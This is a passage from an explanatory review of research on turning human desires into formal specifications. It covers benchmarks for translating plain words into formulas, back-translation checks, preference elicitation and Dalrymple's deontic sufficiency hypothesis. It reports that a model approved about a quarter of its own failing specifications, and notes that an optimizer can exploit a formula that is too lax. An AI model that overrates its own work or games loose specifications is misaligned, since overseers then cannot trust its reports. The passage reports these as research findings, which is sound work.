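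A model reads an existing formula, such as □[0,300] closed, and describes it in plain words, such as "the blind stays closed throughout the next 300 seconds." The developers then train a model on many such pairs, with the description as the question and the formula as the answer. Describing a formula is easier than writing one because the formula already contains every threshold, interval and operator that the description needs. To turn a sentence into a formula, the model often has to choose between several readings of the sentence or supply a number that the speaker left out.

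In reversed pairs, a model describes an existing formula in plain words, and the description becomes the question and the formula the answer. The answers are therefore genuine formal texts, and any awkward wording from the model appears only in the questions. But if a description is false, training on the pair reinforces a mistranslation. The descriptions also differ from real requests. If a formula has a threshold of 18 degrees, its description will probably mention 18 degrees, whereas a parent would ask for the room to be warm. This training should therefore help most with sentences that are already close to formulas.

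### Soundness and completeness

A formal specification is sound if it allows nothing that the plain words forbid (F ⊆ S), complete if it allows everything that the words allow (S ⊆ F), and faithful if it is both. Soundness matters more for safety because, if the words allow only acceptable trajectories, a sound specification does too (F ⊆ W). Incompleteness usually only reduces usefulness.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, explain the two properties with a programming exercise. A program receives a sorted array of numbers and a number k. It has to return the leftmost position of k, counting from zero, or −1 if k does not occur. Its specification has two parts. The precondition describes which inputs are valid, and the postcondition describes which outputs are correct for a valid input. Each part can be too strict or too lax, so there are four kinds of mistake, and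 each needs its own kind of test:

| Wrong specification | Test that exposes it | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Every number in the array must be larger than the one before | Rejects the valid array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | precondition incomplete |
| Only the length of the array has to be right | Accepts the unsorted array 3, 2, 3 | precondition unsound |
| The output must be a position where k occurs | Rejects −1 for k = 24, which is not in 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | postcondition incomplete |
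| The output may be −1 or any position where k occurs | Accepts position 3 for k = 20, although the leftmost is position 1 | postcondition unsound |

A postcondition that is too weak lets a wrong program pass, and so does a precondition that is too strict, because a proof covers only the inputs that the precondition admits. The first specification in the table excludes the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, so a program could return nonsense for it and still pass verification. The second doesn't require the array to be sorted, so a correct binary search, which relies on sorted input, would fail. Desires that apply only under some condition have the same problem as preconditions. A noise limit that holds "whenever the hall is open to the public" allows any amount of noise during a rehearsal, so an overly narrow condition makes F larger.

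### Tests that competitors wrote

Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark, Verus-SpecBench, on this scheme and published it in May 2026. It contains 581 tasks from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. In each task, a model reads a problem in plain English and writes the precondition and postcondition in Verus, a verification tool for the programming language Rust, but does not have to write a program that solves the problem.

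The tests come from Codeforces's official test cases and from its "hacks", which are inputs that competitors design to break another competitor's program after it has passed the official tests. The precondition should accept the inputs that Codeforces accepts as valid and reject the rest. For a valid input, the site's checker also judges the output of the program under attack, and the postcondition should agree with that verdict. Each task has about 230 tests on average, covering valid inputs, invalid inputs, correct outputs and incorrect outputs. Hacks are valuable because people wrote them against real programs that had seemed correct, so they tend to test conditions that are easy to forget.

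A specification in Verus is a logical statement and normally can't run like a program. The evaluator first tries to prove that the statement accepts or rejects each test case. If it can prove neither, it compiles the statement into an ordinary Rust function and runs it. A specification passes only if it gives the right verdict on every test. The models worked as agents, with documentation, a shell, a worked example and three sample tests, and could spend up to $2.50 and 75 minutes on each task.

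Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 77.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. Three open-weight models passed between 21.5% and 25.5%. These models date from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. The scores reflect familiarity with Verus as well as understanding of the problem, since many of the open models' failures were specifications that didn't compile. At least 86% of the tasks are feasible, because one or more of the models wrote a specification for each that passed every check.

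If Agarwal and colleagues had counted only the tests for completeness, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%, almost 19 points above its actual score. The difference comes from specifications that accepted everything they should but also something they should not. The setup may have encouraged this, since all three sample tests checked completeness rather than soundness. For 187 of the problems where GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a wrong specification, the researchers could also check whether it could solve the problem in Python, and it solved 153. It had evidently understood what those programs should do, but stating this as a condition on all inputs and outputs is a separate skill.

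Agarwal and colleagues also asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications. It approved 49 (26%) of the 191 that compiled but failed a test. This result covers only one model judging its own work, but it is a warning for projects without such tests, where a model's opinion may be the only check available.

Passing 230 tests doesn't prove that a specification is faithful, so 77.8% may be an overestimate. A stricter method can produce scores that are far too low. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications for 164 short programming problems in the proof assistant Rocq. Their method counts a specification as accepting a correct example only if a model proves that it does. The best of six models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 28%. But when Yang and colleagues ran the check for correct examples on specifications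 written by human experts, the best model could complete the proofs for only 50 of the 164. Most of the apparent failure therefore probably reflects the difficulty of the proofs, and the two benchmarks can't be compared.

### A planning figure from 2024

The most discouraging figure on translation comes from research on planning, where only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a planning language, kept their meaning on one benchmark. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call specification the bottleneck because of this result in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of AI agents. They acknowledge that the evidence is thin, and give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty.

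Both ends of that range come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The lower number is for OpenAI's GPT-4o without worked examples, and the higher one is for Google's Gemma 2 27B after extra training on the task. A planning task in PDDL consists of two files. The domain file is a small world model that lists the possible facts and actions, and the problem file gives the starting state and the goal. Zuo and colleagues gave the models the domain file and an English description, and asked them to write the problem file. The tasks involved stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

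Checking whether a file was correct was difficult because many different files can describe the same task. Zuo and colleagues' program turns each file into a graph of objects and facts. It adds the facts that must also be true whenever the goal is reached, then looks for a one-to-one match between the objects in the model's file and those in a reference file. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right task. Many errors came from models ignoring the domain file and adding object types it did not contain, apparently from other versions of the same puzzles in their training data.

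The figure is now badly out of date. In October 2026, Vaccarino and colleagues reported results for newer models on 300 of the benchmark's problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 79.7% with its first drafts. They also found that 58 of the 300 descriptions contradicted their own reference answers because of errors in the software that generated the text, so the best achievable score was 80.7%. Sonnet solved 239 of the 242 problems with consistent answers. The errors affect half of the floor-tile problems, or about a fifth of the whole test set, and can't account for GPT-4o's low score in 2024. Smaller models still score lower, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 58% and Qwen3-Coder 30B at only 15%.

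Strong models can now translate a clear description into a known planning vocabulary almost routinely, but tasks with time and quantities seem to be harder. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested the small model GPT-4.1 mini on 60 such tasks, with one worked example for each type. The pipeline accepted 73% of the model's files, meaning that they were valid, had a solution and satisfied a second model acting as critic. Only 7% matched the reference, but the match is so strict that a correct file can fail it, so the true rate lies between the two figures. The researchers also read 24 files from across their experiments and agreed with the critic on 13. Of the 12 files the critic had accepted, three misstated the task.

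### Describing a formula without seeing the request

Tests and reference answers take a lot of work to produce, and for a new desire neither exists. Back-translation needs only the request and the formula. Lean Workbook, a 2024 collection of formal mathematics, already used it as a filter. In their October 2026 paper on the tool claimcheck, Amster and colleagues measure how much back-translation helps and which parts of the procedure matter.

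Claimcheck uses two models. The first reads the formal text, without seeing the request, and describes in plain English what it guarantees. The second, the judge, compares this description with the request and decides whether they express the same guarantee. In one example, the request is to remove the front element of an array, but the formal text requires the result to equal the original array from position 0 up to but not including the last position. The first model describes this as all the elements except the last one, and the judge easily detects that the formal text removes the last element instead of the first.

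The first model must not see the request, because it would then tend to read the request's meaning into the formula. After reading "remove the front element", it may describe an expression about a shortened array as removing the front element. When Amster and colleagues showed the first model the request, the share of wrong specifications that claimcheck caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

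The benchmark by Amster and colleagues has 3,234 pairs, each made up of a request and a text in one of four formal languages. Earlier benchmarks often produced wrong examples by damaging correct ones, so a judge could score well just by detecting that somebody had edited the text. To prevent this, Amster and colleagues rewrote about a thousand formal texts in ways that provably keep the meaning, for example by adding a double negation. A judge's score is the average of the share of faithful pairs it confirms and the share of unfaithful pairs it disputes.

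With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the first model and Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, claimcheck scored between 87.9 and 93.1, depending on the language. When Sonnet saw the request and the formal text together in a single call, it scored 79.6 to 84.0. Part of this difference comes from a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors that claimcheck gives its judge. Giving the single call the same list raised its scores, leaving a gain of 4.2 to 6.0 points from the two-step procedure.

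Most of that gain comes from fewer false alarms. Claimcheck caught more of the wrong specifications than the single call that had the list only in Dafny. It caught fewer in the other three languages, including Lean, where it caught 88.4% and the single call caught 95.9%. A safety project might therefore prefer the single call for Lean despite its lower average, because a missed error leaves F larger than anybody intended, while a false alarm creates some extra work. Amster and colleagues also mention an earlier comparison in which a direct judge clearly outperformed back-translation, so the advantage of back-translation is not settled.

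The gain also depends on the judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge tested, scored 91.4 to 94.8 in a single call without any help. With the list, it came within a point of its claimcheck score in every language. Amster and colleagues conclude that back-translation substitutes for an ability that weaker judges lack. A weak judge has trouble reading formal text and guesses its meaning from the request, whereas a strong judge can read the text itself and learns little from another model's description. However, they compared judges only on a variant of claimcheck that shows the judge both the formal text and the description. With Sonnet as the judge, that variant scored 1.4 to 4.5 points lower than the version that hides the formal text. Nobody has yet reported how the version that hides the text performs with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

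### Feedback in temporal logic

Ye and Yin have the user act as the judge. Their system writes a formula, describes it in plain language and shows the user only the description. The user of the projector blind reads that the blind "is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds" and answers that it must stay closed throughout. The system then writes a new formula, and this can continue for up to ten rounds.

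They compare this with an electronic amplifier, in which an accurate feedback path makes up for an inaccurate amplifier. The translation from English into logic is unreliable, but the translation back is accurate, so users can correct errors they could not have found by reading the formula. On 500 requirements that experts had written for driver assistance, drones, smart homes and warehouse vehicles, the two strongest models got about 89% right at the first attempt. With feedback, the four strongest reached 98.0% to 99.2%. Telling a model only that its formula was wrong and that it should try again helped much less. The strongest model reached 89.9% this way, against 99.5% when told what was wrong.

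A model may not be able to use the feedback it receives. Qwen2.5-3B, which repaired the formula for the blind, failed on a request with four parts: a robot had to stay still for fifteen minutes, pick up food in a certain period, deliver it within two minutes and never exceed a speed limit. The first formula covered only the first part and turned fifteen minutes into fifteen seconds. The model had corrected the duration by the fourth round, but then repeated the same formula until the tenth, although the feedback listed the three missing parts each time.

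In the large experiment, another model simulated the user, deciding whether each description was right and writing the corrections. Experts checked 634 of the formulas the system accepted and found 629 correct, which suggests that the simulated user was a good judge. Ye and Yin also ran 280 sessions with real people, who accepted a formula in 72.1% of them. With the four strongest models, the rate ranged from 92.5% to 100%. These rates measure how often people accepted a formula, and a person can accept a wrong one by approving its description too quickly.

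The evidence that descriptions are easier to judge than formulas also calls for caution. Verdicts based on back-translation agreed with experts in 398 of 400 cases (99.5%), while direct comparisons of formula and request agreed in 92.8% and 94.4%. But three models worked together on the back-translation, and each direct comparison used only one, so some of the advantage may come from the extra models.

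### From program text to human desires

The best results above share two conditions that most human desires don't meet. The first is a ready-made vocabulary. Planetarium gives the model every fact and action it may use, and Verus-SpecBench fixes the form of the inputs and outputs in advance. *PDDLCoder* (2026) describes a harder benchmark, which withholds the list of possible facts and the effects of actions, so the model has to work out what the formal description must contain. A desire such as "nobody should be worse off" also comes without this information, and it doesn't list the people it covers.

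Without a fixed vocabulary, a translator can copy an English phrase into a formula as a variable, as with stationary_in_room in one of Ye and Yin's formulas. Connecting that variable to the world model is easy for a robot in a room. But if a translator turned "never hurt anyone" into □¬hurt, all the difficult work of connecting "hurt" to the world model would remain.

Informal wording may be a smaller obstacle. Huang and Zhang (2024), in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, found that translation got worse as descriptions became more natural. In Balyo and colleagues' study, the 2025 models coped well with goals from people who had never seen the world model, but the goals were short and about games. Rosa and colleagues note that even the freer descriptions in their experiments fall short of open-ended user language.

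The other condition is a way to tell correct results from incorrect ones. Codeforces can turn a hack into a test because it can already check whether an input is valid, and its checker can judge any output. Many people also have a reason to look for inputs that everyone else missed. No such checker exists for "don't hurt anyone". A project could write a few hundred situations, collect people's verdicts on them, and run the formula on the same situations, much as Agarwal and colleagues' evaluator does. This would catch gross mistakes such as writing ◇ instead of □. But the verdicts would be opinions, and the tests would cover only the situations that somebody had thought of.

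Vague words cause a deeper problem, because soundness and completeness require S to have a definite boundary. In a programming competition it nearly does, since problem setters try to leave no room for interpretation. The word "hurt" has many borderline cases, such as a vaccination, an insult and a fair dismissal from a job. Two formulas can treat these cases differently and both be reasonable translations. There is then no single correct answer for scoring the translator, and the person who used the word should choose between the formulas. Even among Ye and Yin's 500 technical requirements, 43 lacked information needed for the formula.

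High accuracy on single sentences also doesn't ensure that a whole list is translated faithfully. Suppose a plan has thirty desiderata and each translation has a 99.2% chance of being faithful, the best rate with feedback in Ye and Yin's main comparison of seven models. If the errors are independent, the chance that all thirty are faithful is 0.992³⁰, or about 79%. At 77.8%, the best score on Verus-SpecBench, the chance is about one in 2,000. This calculation is crude, because some errors only make a formula too strict and others tend to occur together. But a system that searches for the easiest way to satisfy the list can exploit a single formula that is too lax.

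Back-translation should carry over better than the other checks because it needs no tests or reference answer. People can read a description of a formula about noise as easily as one about a blind. But the description has to include the definitions the formula depends on. If the formula contains a variable "harmed" and the description uses the same word, the reader will agree without learning how the world model defines harm. Including the definitions makes the description long, and Amster and colleagues tested only single contracts and theorems that a reader can take in at once.

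The checks in this section compare a formula only with the request, or with tests and answers that somebody derived from the request. None of them would catch the loud fan, because the parent's request for a warm room didn't mention it.

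## Asking people what they want

The requirement about noise has to come from the parent, because a faithful translation adds nothing to what they said. Elicitation is meant to bring S closer to W by obtaining information that the first statement lacks. Even a model that is excellent at temporal logic can't determine from that statement that this baby wakes at the sound of a fan. It has to ask the parent, or make a guess for the parent to confirm.

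### What the first statement leaves out

Some wishes are tacit, meaning people act on them but can't easily put them into words. A newspaper reader can tell at a glance whether an article looks interesting, but would struggle to say how much its length matters compared with its topic.

Other wishes seem too obvious to mention. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from the current account, which leads to overdraft fees. The customer never mentioned the credit card because they assumed the chatbot would use it, just as the parent assumed the heating would be quiet.

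People also form some wishes only when they see a case. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed people writing criteria for judging a language model's outputs, and found that they had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. As they graded, they added criteria for new kinds of bad output and reinterpreted existing criteria, which the paper calls criteria drift. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found the same among experts, and raises the question of how far such changes are genuine rather than reactions to the outputs people happened to see.

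The reason for a gap affects how to fill it. A direct question can bring out an assumption about credit cards, but when a wish forms only in response to a case, somebody has to invent the case first.

### Ways of asking

Much of the current research goes back to Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. In their method, a language model reads the conversation so far and writes the question that it expects to reveal most about what the person wants. They tried open questions, general yes-or-no questions, and invented borderline cases. To learn when someone thinks it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, for example, the model might describe a starving thief and a loaf that would otherwise go to waste. Later researchers added choices between two outcomes, and concrete examples that the person confirms or rejects. For the baby's room, the five ways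 of asking could look like this:

| Way of asking | Question to the parent |
|---|---|
| Open question | What tends to wake the baby? |
| General yes-or-no question | Does noise wake the baby? |
| Borderline case | Would you accept a night at 20 degrees with a fan as loud as a hairdryer? |
| Choice between outcomes | Which is better, 17 degrees and silence, or 20 degrees and a humming fan? |
| Confirming an example | The room falls to 17.9 degrees for one minute, and the rule counts this as a failure. Is that right? |

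An open question can reveal something the model had not considered, but it takes more effort to answer, and the model has to interpret the answer. A verdict on a borderline case is direct evidence about W because it shows whether one trajectory is acceptable, but it doesn't give the reason. A parent who rejects the loud fan may object to the noise or to the draught. A choice between two outcomes shows which of two things matters more to the parent, although the parent may find both nights unacceptable.

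### Choosing the most informative question

People will answer only so many questions, so a system needs some way to choose among them. A common choice is the question with the highest expected information gain. The system starts with a list of candidate readings of the request and a probability for each. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of reading i. The entropy is 0 bits when one reading is certain and 1 bit when two readings are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question q is the average amount by which the answer reduces the entropy:

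EIG(q) = H − Σ_y P(y) H_y

Here y stands for a possible answer, P(y) for the probability of receiving it, and H_y for the entropy that remains afterwards.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives a request with two readings: remove duplicates from a list of numbers. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, so that 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4. It could also mean dropping every number that occurs more than once, which leaves 1, 3, 4. Suppose the two readings are equally likely, so H is 1 bit. The system asks whether 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should become 1, 2, 3, 4. Either answer settles the matter, so the gain is

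1 − (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0) = 1 bit

If the system instead asks whether 1, 2, 3 should stay as it is, the answer is yes under both readings, so the gain is 0.

If the person gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the first reading has a probability of 0.9 after a "yes", which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy. A "no" leaves the same amount. The gain falls to 0.53 bits, and a second question about another list becomes worthwhile.

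For requests in everyday language, a language model can supply both the questions and the probabilities. *APRICOT* (2024), a system for household robots, has a model write yes-or-no questions for each pair of candidate preferences. The model then simulates a user with each preference to estimate how that user would answer. Scores based on such estimates agree fairly well with human judgement. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a graduate-level annotator picked, from each of 200 pairs of questions, the one that would better narrow down the candidates, and 153 times this was the question with the higher expected gain.

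However, the formula measures uncertainty only among the readings on the list. If every candidate reading of the parent's request is about temperature, they all imply the same answer to a question about noise. That question then has an expected gain of zero, the lowest possible score, even though it is the most useful one to ask. An open question avoids this problem because the parent can mention something that isn't on the list.

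The formula also doesn't account for the harm that a wrong reading could do. Suppose one reading has a probability of 1% and would let the system deafen people. A question that settles whether this reading is right yields at most 0.08 bits, while a question about a matter of taste with two equally likely answers yields a full bit. A system that has to avoid catastrophes would need to weight each question by the potential harm.

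### Whether asking helps

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of the 2023 paper, report experiments with 388 people. Each person spent five minutes conveying their preferences on one of three subjects: which articles they would read, when stealing bread is acceptable, or what a valid email address looks like. Some answered questions from GPT-4, some wrote a paragraph, and some of those assigned to articles labelled existing examples. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from what they had conveyed. Methods scored higher if they reached good predictions quickly.

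Open questions did better than the older methods for articles and email addresses, but only matched the written paragraph for stealing bread. Participants found the questions no more demanding than writing, and said the conversations raised considerations they hadn't anticipated. The stealing bread result is the most relevant to the elicitors' job because it concerns moral judgement, but about 30 people tried each method there, so the study could easily have missed a modest advantage. The score also averages over all the test cases, so a system can score well by predicting most of someone's judgements and still miss a situation they would find intolerable.

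Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, used GPT-4 with a statistical model that selects questions by expected information gain. GPT-4 listed ten features that might matter to a newspaper reader, such as whether an article is about science. The statistical model tracked how much weight the reader might give each feature and selected the pair of articles whose comparison was expected to reveal the most about those weights. GPT-4 then put the choice into words. With about 40 people in each condition, this method predicted people's choices of articles more accurately than GPT-4 did when it both asked the questions and made the predictions. The method considers only the ten features that GPT-4 lists at the start.

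Researchers have since trained models to ask questions. *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (2025), for example, uses information gain as the training reward. Tests suggest that ordinary models need such help. In *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), seven models interviewed a simulated customer about 101 websites. The customer began with a brief request, such as a site for searching stocks and generating reports, and revealed further requirements only if a question touched on them. The interviewer could ask up to 20 questions, one at a time. The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, uncovered 32% of the unstated requirements. GPT-5.2 uncovered 13%, although it nearly always used all 20 questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 uncovered 8% and stopped after about six.

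The models uncovered some requirements about what the site should do and contain, but almost none about its visual style. The loud fan is similar. People notice the problem as soon as they encounter it, but it has little to do with the stated purpose, so a model that asks about the purpose misses it. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) also notes that free-form interviews by language models tend to begin with generic questions and miss unstated requirements, and it gives the model a structured record of interviewing experience. Stronger models have come out since Jin and colleagues' test, so the percentages are probably too low for current models. The simulated customer also had a fixed list of wishes, whereas a real customer may form new wishes during the interview.

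### Goals that people left out

A model can also infer a person's unstated wishes from other things it knows about them. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a description of a cybersecurity company's software and the transcripts of twelve roughly hour-long interviews at the company. In one interview, someone asked for a single place to see how analysts were performing. The model inferred two further requirements, which were software to fill in the notes for one-on-one meetings and software to transcribe and screen the analysts' calls. Two experts at the company judged that, on average, 75% of such inferred requirements would be useful.

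The model's output is best treated as a list of things to ask people about, because they may not want something even if it is useful. For example, screening every call saves team leads time, but the analysts might object to it. Sivakumar and colleagues also present the output as a way to start further discussion.

Sikes and Sreedharan tested inference in a setting where they knew every goal. They generated 500 planning problems, such as a robot stacking blocks or a rover collecting samples, and removed one to five goals from the robot's file in each. The models received this file, the plan the person expected the robot to follow, and the person's partly false beliefs about the starting situation. They had to name every goal, including the missing ones. The plan contains clues to these, since a person who expects the rover to calibrate a camera, for instance, probably wants a picture.

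When the prompt only requested the goals, no model asked a question first. In a second experiment, the prompts told the models to ask questions, and another language model that knew the goals answered them. Gemma-4-26B named exactly the right goals in 42% to 47% of the block-stacking problems, depending on the prompt, compared with 11% to 13% in the first experiment. But Qwen3.5-27B's score on the rover problems fell from 52% to 37% with one prompt and from 43% to 32% with the other.

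Part of the explanation is that the models invented goals more often after asking. With one of the prompts, the share of Qwen's answers that contained an invented goal rose from about 11% to 36%. The simulated person also made mistakes, such as claiming that an incomplete list of goals was complete. An exact match treats invented and missed goals as equally bad, although only missed goals make F larger. Asking increased the share of missing goals that Gemma found in all five kinds of problem with both prompts, while for Qwen the result depended on the prompt.

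These are small open models, and a machine simulated the person answering their questions, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a leading model would learn from a real person. But the simulated person often listed the goals outright, and the models still got many of the problems wrong. An elicitor therefore has to use the answers correctly as well as get them.

### Confirming examples

Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, so each question should be as useful as possible. TiCoder applies this to programming. A language model writes several programs for a request, and some tests that each pair an input with a proposed output. TiCoder runs every program on every test and shows the user the test for which the share of programs that pass is closest to half. The user answers that the proposed output is right, wrong or undefined, and TiCoder discards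 the programs that are inconsistent with the answer.

In Lahiri's example, someone asks for the elements that two lists share. TiCoder proposes that the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 share 2, 2. The user says no, which shows that they want each shared element only once. Choosing a test that splits the programs in half is a simple form of maximizing expected information gain. If all the programs are equally likely and the user never errs, an even split gains one bit, while a test that separates one program from four others gains 0.72 bits.

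Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024). (Lahiri calls them professional developers, but nine worked in academia.) In each of three tasks, the participants had to pick the correct program out of five, or say that none was correct. Without TiCoder, they were right 40% of the time. This rose to 84% when they first judged two proposed tests, and they reported much less mental effort. When they had to supply the outputs themselves, they were right 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

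Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on 427 short Python problems with a simulated user who never made a mistake. GPT-4's first choice of program was correct in 67% of cases without questions, in 82% after one question and in 84% after five. Real users would gain less because they make mistakes.

In both experiments, participants judged examples against a precise description of what the program should do. A parent judging invented nights has no such description and may be working out what they want as they answer. The format should still work here, because people can judge a described night without reading a formula.

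### Naming what matters and adjusting the weights

In the roadmap by Turan and colleagues, people name the features of a decision that matter to them and adjust the weights on the measures that the system proposes. The system scores each possible outcome x as

U(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

where fᵢ(x) is the outcome's value on measure i, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. All the weights start at 1/n. The system generates a varied set of outcomes, including the best one for each feature, and places them on a line from worst to best. As the person moves a slider to change a weight, the outcomes change places.

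Suppose a town compares two budgets. Budget A scores 0.9 for fairness (one minus the Gini coefficient) and 0.4 for total benefit, while budget B scores 0.6 and 0.8. With equal weights, A gets 0.65 and B gets 0.70. If someone raises the weight on fairness to 0.7, A gets 0.75 and B gets 0.66. The order changes at a fairness weight of about 0.57. The person doesn't need to know what that number means, because they can adjust the weight until the order looks right.

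Turan and colleagues proposed this scheme without testing it, but Handa and colleagues provide some related evidence. They asked newspaper readers to rank the ten features by importance, but these rankings predicted the readers' choices poorly. Weights that the statistical model had inferred from earlier choices did better, which suggests that people don't know their own weights very well. The roadmap's sliders may avoid part of the problem, since people see how each weight affects the outcomes. A system could check the result by asking people to make a few direct choices between outcomes and comparing those choices with the sliders' ranking.

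The choice of measure should be checked in the same way. Someone who asks for fairness may want poorer districts to receive more, but measuring fairness by the Gini coefficient of the grants would penalize that. The system could show the person two budgets that the competing measures rank differently and ask which is fairer. A weighted sum allows trade-offs that Dalrymple's features rule out, so it is better suited to dividing a public budget than to expressing a rule against killing people.

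### How the questions affect the answers

Few of these studies deliberately varied the wording, order or number of questions, so most of the evidence about distorted answers is indirect. Li and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-4's questions had led people towards particular views. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after answering the questions with the share who said yes after only writing a paragraph. The shares were close. This is reassuring, but shifts in opposite directions would cancel out, and GPT-4 had no position to promote.

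A model can also steer a conversation through its choice of subject. A participant in Handa and colleagues' study complained that the chatbot ignored much of what they wrote, as if it had its own "agenda". Handa and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's open questions relied too much on its own assumptions about what people like. In their system, the statistical model chooses the question and GPT-4 only words it, which limits this kind of steering. But GPT-4 still writes the list of features, so its assumptions can affect that list.

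Long interviews are likely to tire people, and some of Handa and colleagues' participants objected to hearing the same question again. Li and colleagues found that predictions improved quickly and then levelled off within their five-minute sessions. A list of thirty desiderata might well take an hour, and sessions this short can't show whether people answer more carelessly by then. Easier questions help, since participants found borderline cases and yes-or-no questions less demanding than writing a paragraph. Stopping sooner also helps. When Jin and colleagues let GPT-5.2 reason before each question, it asked about eight questions instead of 20 and still found 11% of the unstated requirements.

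The form of a question can change what people convey. When Handa and colleagues showed people a list of the features behind each choice, without GPT-4's wording, their answers predicted what they wanted to read much less well. Criteria drift suggests that the order of cases also matters, because each case can change the standard people apply to the next. An elicitor could ask someone about the same case twice, in different words and at different points in the interview. If the answers differ, the person's wish isn't settled, and it is too early to write it into a formula.

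People may also accept a proposal because a machine made it, which is called automation bias. Li and colleagues mention this risk but didn't test it. The closest evidence comes from one of Fakhoury and colleagues' tasks, in which a program had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output agreed with it, but half of those who didn't see it answered 3. The people who agreed may have relied on the proposal, and Fakhoury and colleagues warn that they might not have noticed if it had been wrong. But in another task, both proposed outputs were wrong and every participant rejected them. Perhaps people catch obvious errors and defer to the machine when they are unsure, but only about five people saw each version of a task.

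Hiding the proposed answer forces people to think for themselves, but in this study it also led to more mistakes. A simpler safeguard is to mix in some proposals that are known to be wrong and count how many the person approves. People also need a way to say that they don't know, because TiCoder discards every program that contradicts an answer, and a single mistake can remove all the correct programs. A system that allows for errors would lower the probability of the contradicted programs instead of discarding them. In the example with duplicates, if a person errs one time in ten, the rejected reading keeps a probability of 10%, which a second question can still raise.

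## When a specification is enough

People will leave some wishes unstated, however well an elicitor asks its questions. How much this matters depends on what the specification has to achieve. A specification is sufficient for satisfaction if people would accept every trajectory it allows (F ⊆ W). It is sufficient for safety if F ⊆ Safe, where Safe is the set of trajectories without a catastrophe. If people never accept a catastrophe, W lies inside Safe, so safety is the easier target.

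Every edge case shows that a specification is not enough to guarantee that the person will be satisfied, but only some show that it is not enough to guarantee safety. Suppose the parent's rules now cover temperature and noise, and the search finds two more nights that meet them. On one night the room smells of paint, and on the other the heater fills it with carbon monoxide. The parent would reject both nights, but only the one with carbon monoxide shows that the specification is unsafe.

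Dalrymple and colleagues' highest level of specification encodes everything that people might want in every context, and the next level down consists of handwritten specifications of comprehensive safety properties. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple (2023) aims for the lower level. He would specify the absence of a catastrophe and perhaps a handful of limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. He admits that even the absence of a catastrophe is hard to specify.

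### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

"Deontic" means "concerning duties", and the hypothesis is that a manageable list of duties can be enough for safety. Dalrymple states it using features, which are functions that score a trajectory at 0 or below. He hypothesizes that people can understand the features, that having all of them near 0 gives reasonable confidence that existential safety is highly probable, and that keeping them at 0 is feasible, with high probability, using scientifically accessible technology.

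Existential safety means, roughly, that humanity neither dies out nor permanently loses control of its future. The hypothesis is weaker than F ⊆ Safe, because it only requires that when every feature is 0, a catastrophe is improbable and people are reasonably confident that it is.

The plan also assumes that the specification will be needed only briefly. According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple is optimistic about finding desiderata that keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody finds a better solution. They warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky, because the system would have great influence throughout that time.

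If all these premises are true, people can write down the features, prove that a policy keeps them near 0, and run the policy for a short time. Humanity would then have more time to work out what it wants in the long run.

Dalrymple's reason for thinking that such features exist is that the target is wide. He expects to find a property Q of trajectories that fits into this chain:

everything our considered values endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ not everyone is killed

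The arrow means "implies". "Our considered values" stands for coherent extrapolated volition, the AI safety term for what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Q allows every trajectory that fulfils all those values and rules out every trajectory in which everyone dies. Dalrymple describes a vast moral gulf between fulfilling all those values and merely avoiding everyone's death, so Q doesn't have to be exact.

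However, a property can fit into this chain and still be useless. "At least a thousand people survive" follows from any decent set of values and rules out killing everyone, but it allows nearly all of humanity to die. Q therefore has to be much closer to the left end than the chain requires. Q can also be too strict. "No blade ever cuts anyone's skin" fails the left-hand implication because our considered values surely endorse surgery.

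### Boundaries as desiderata

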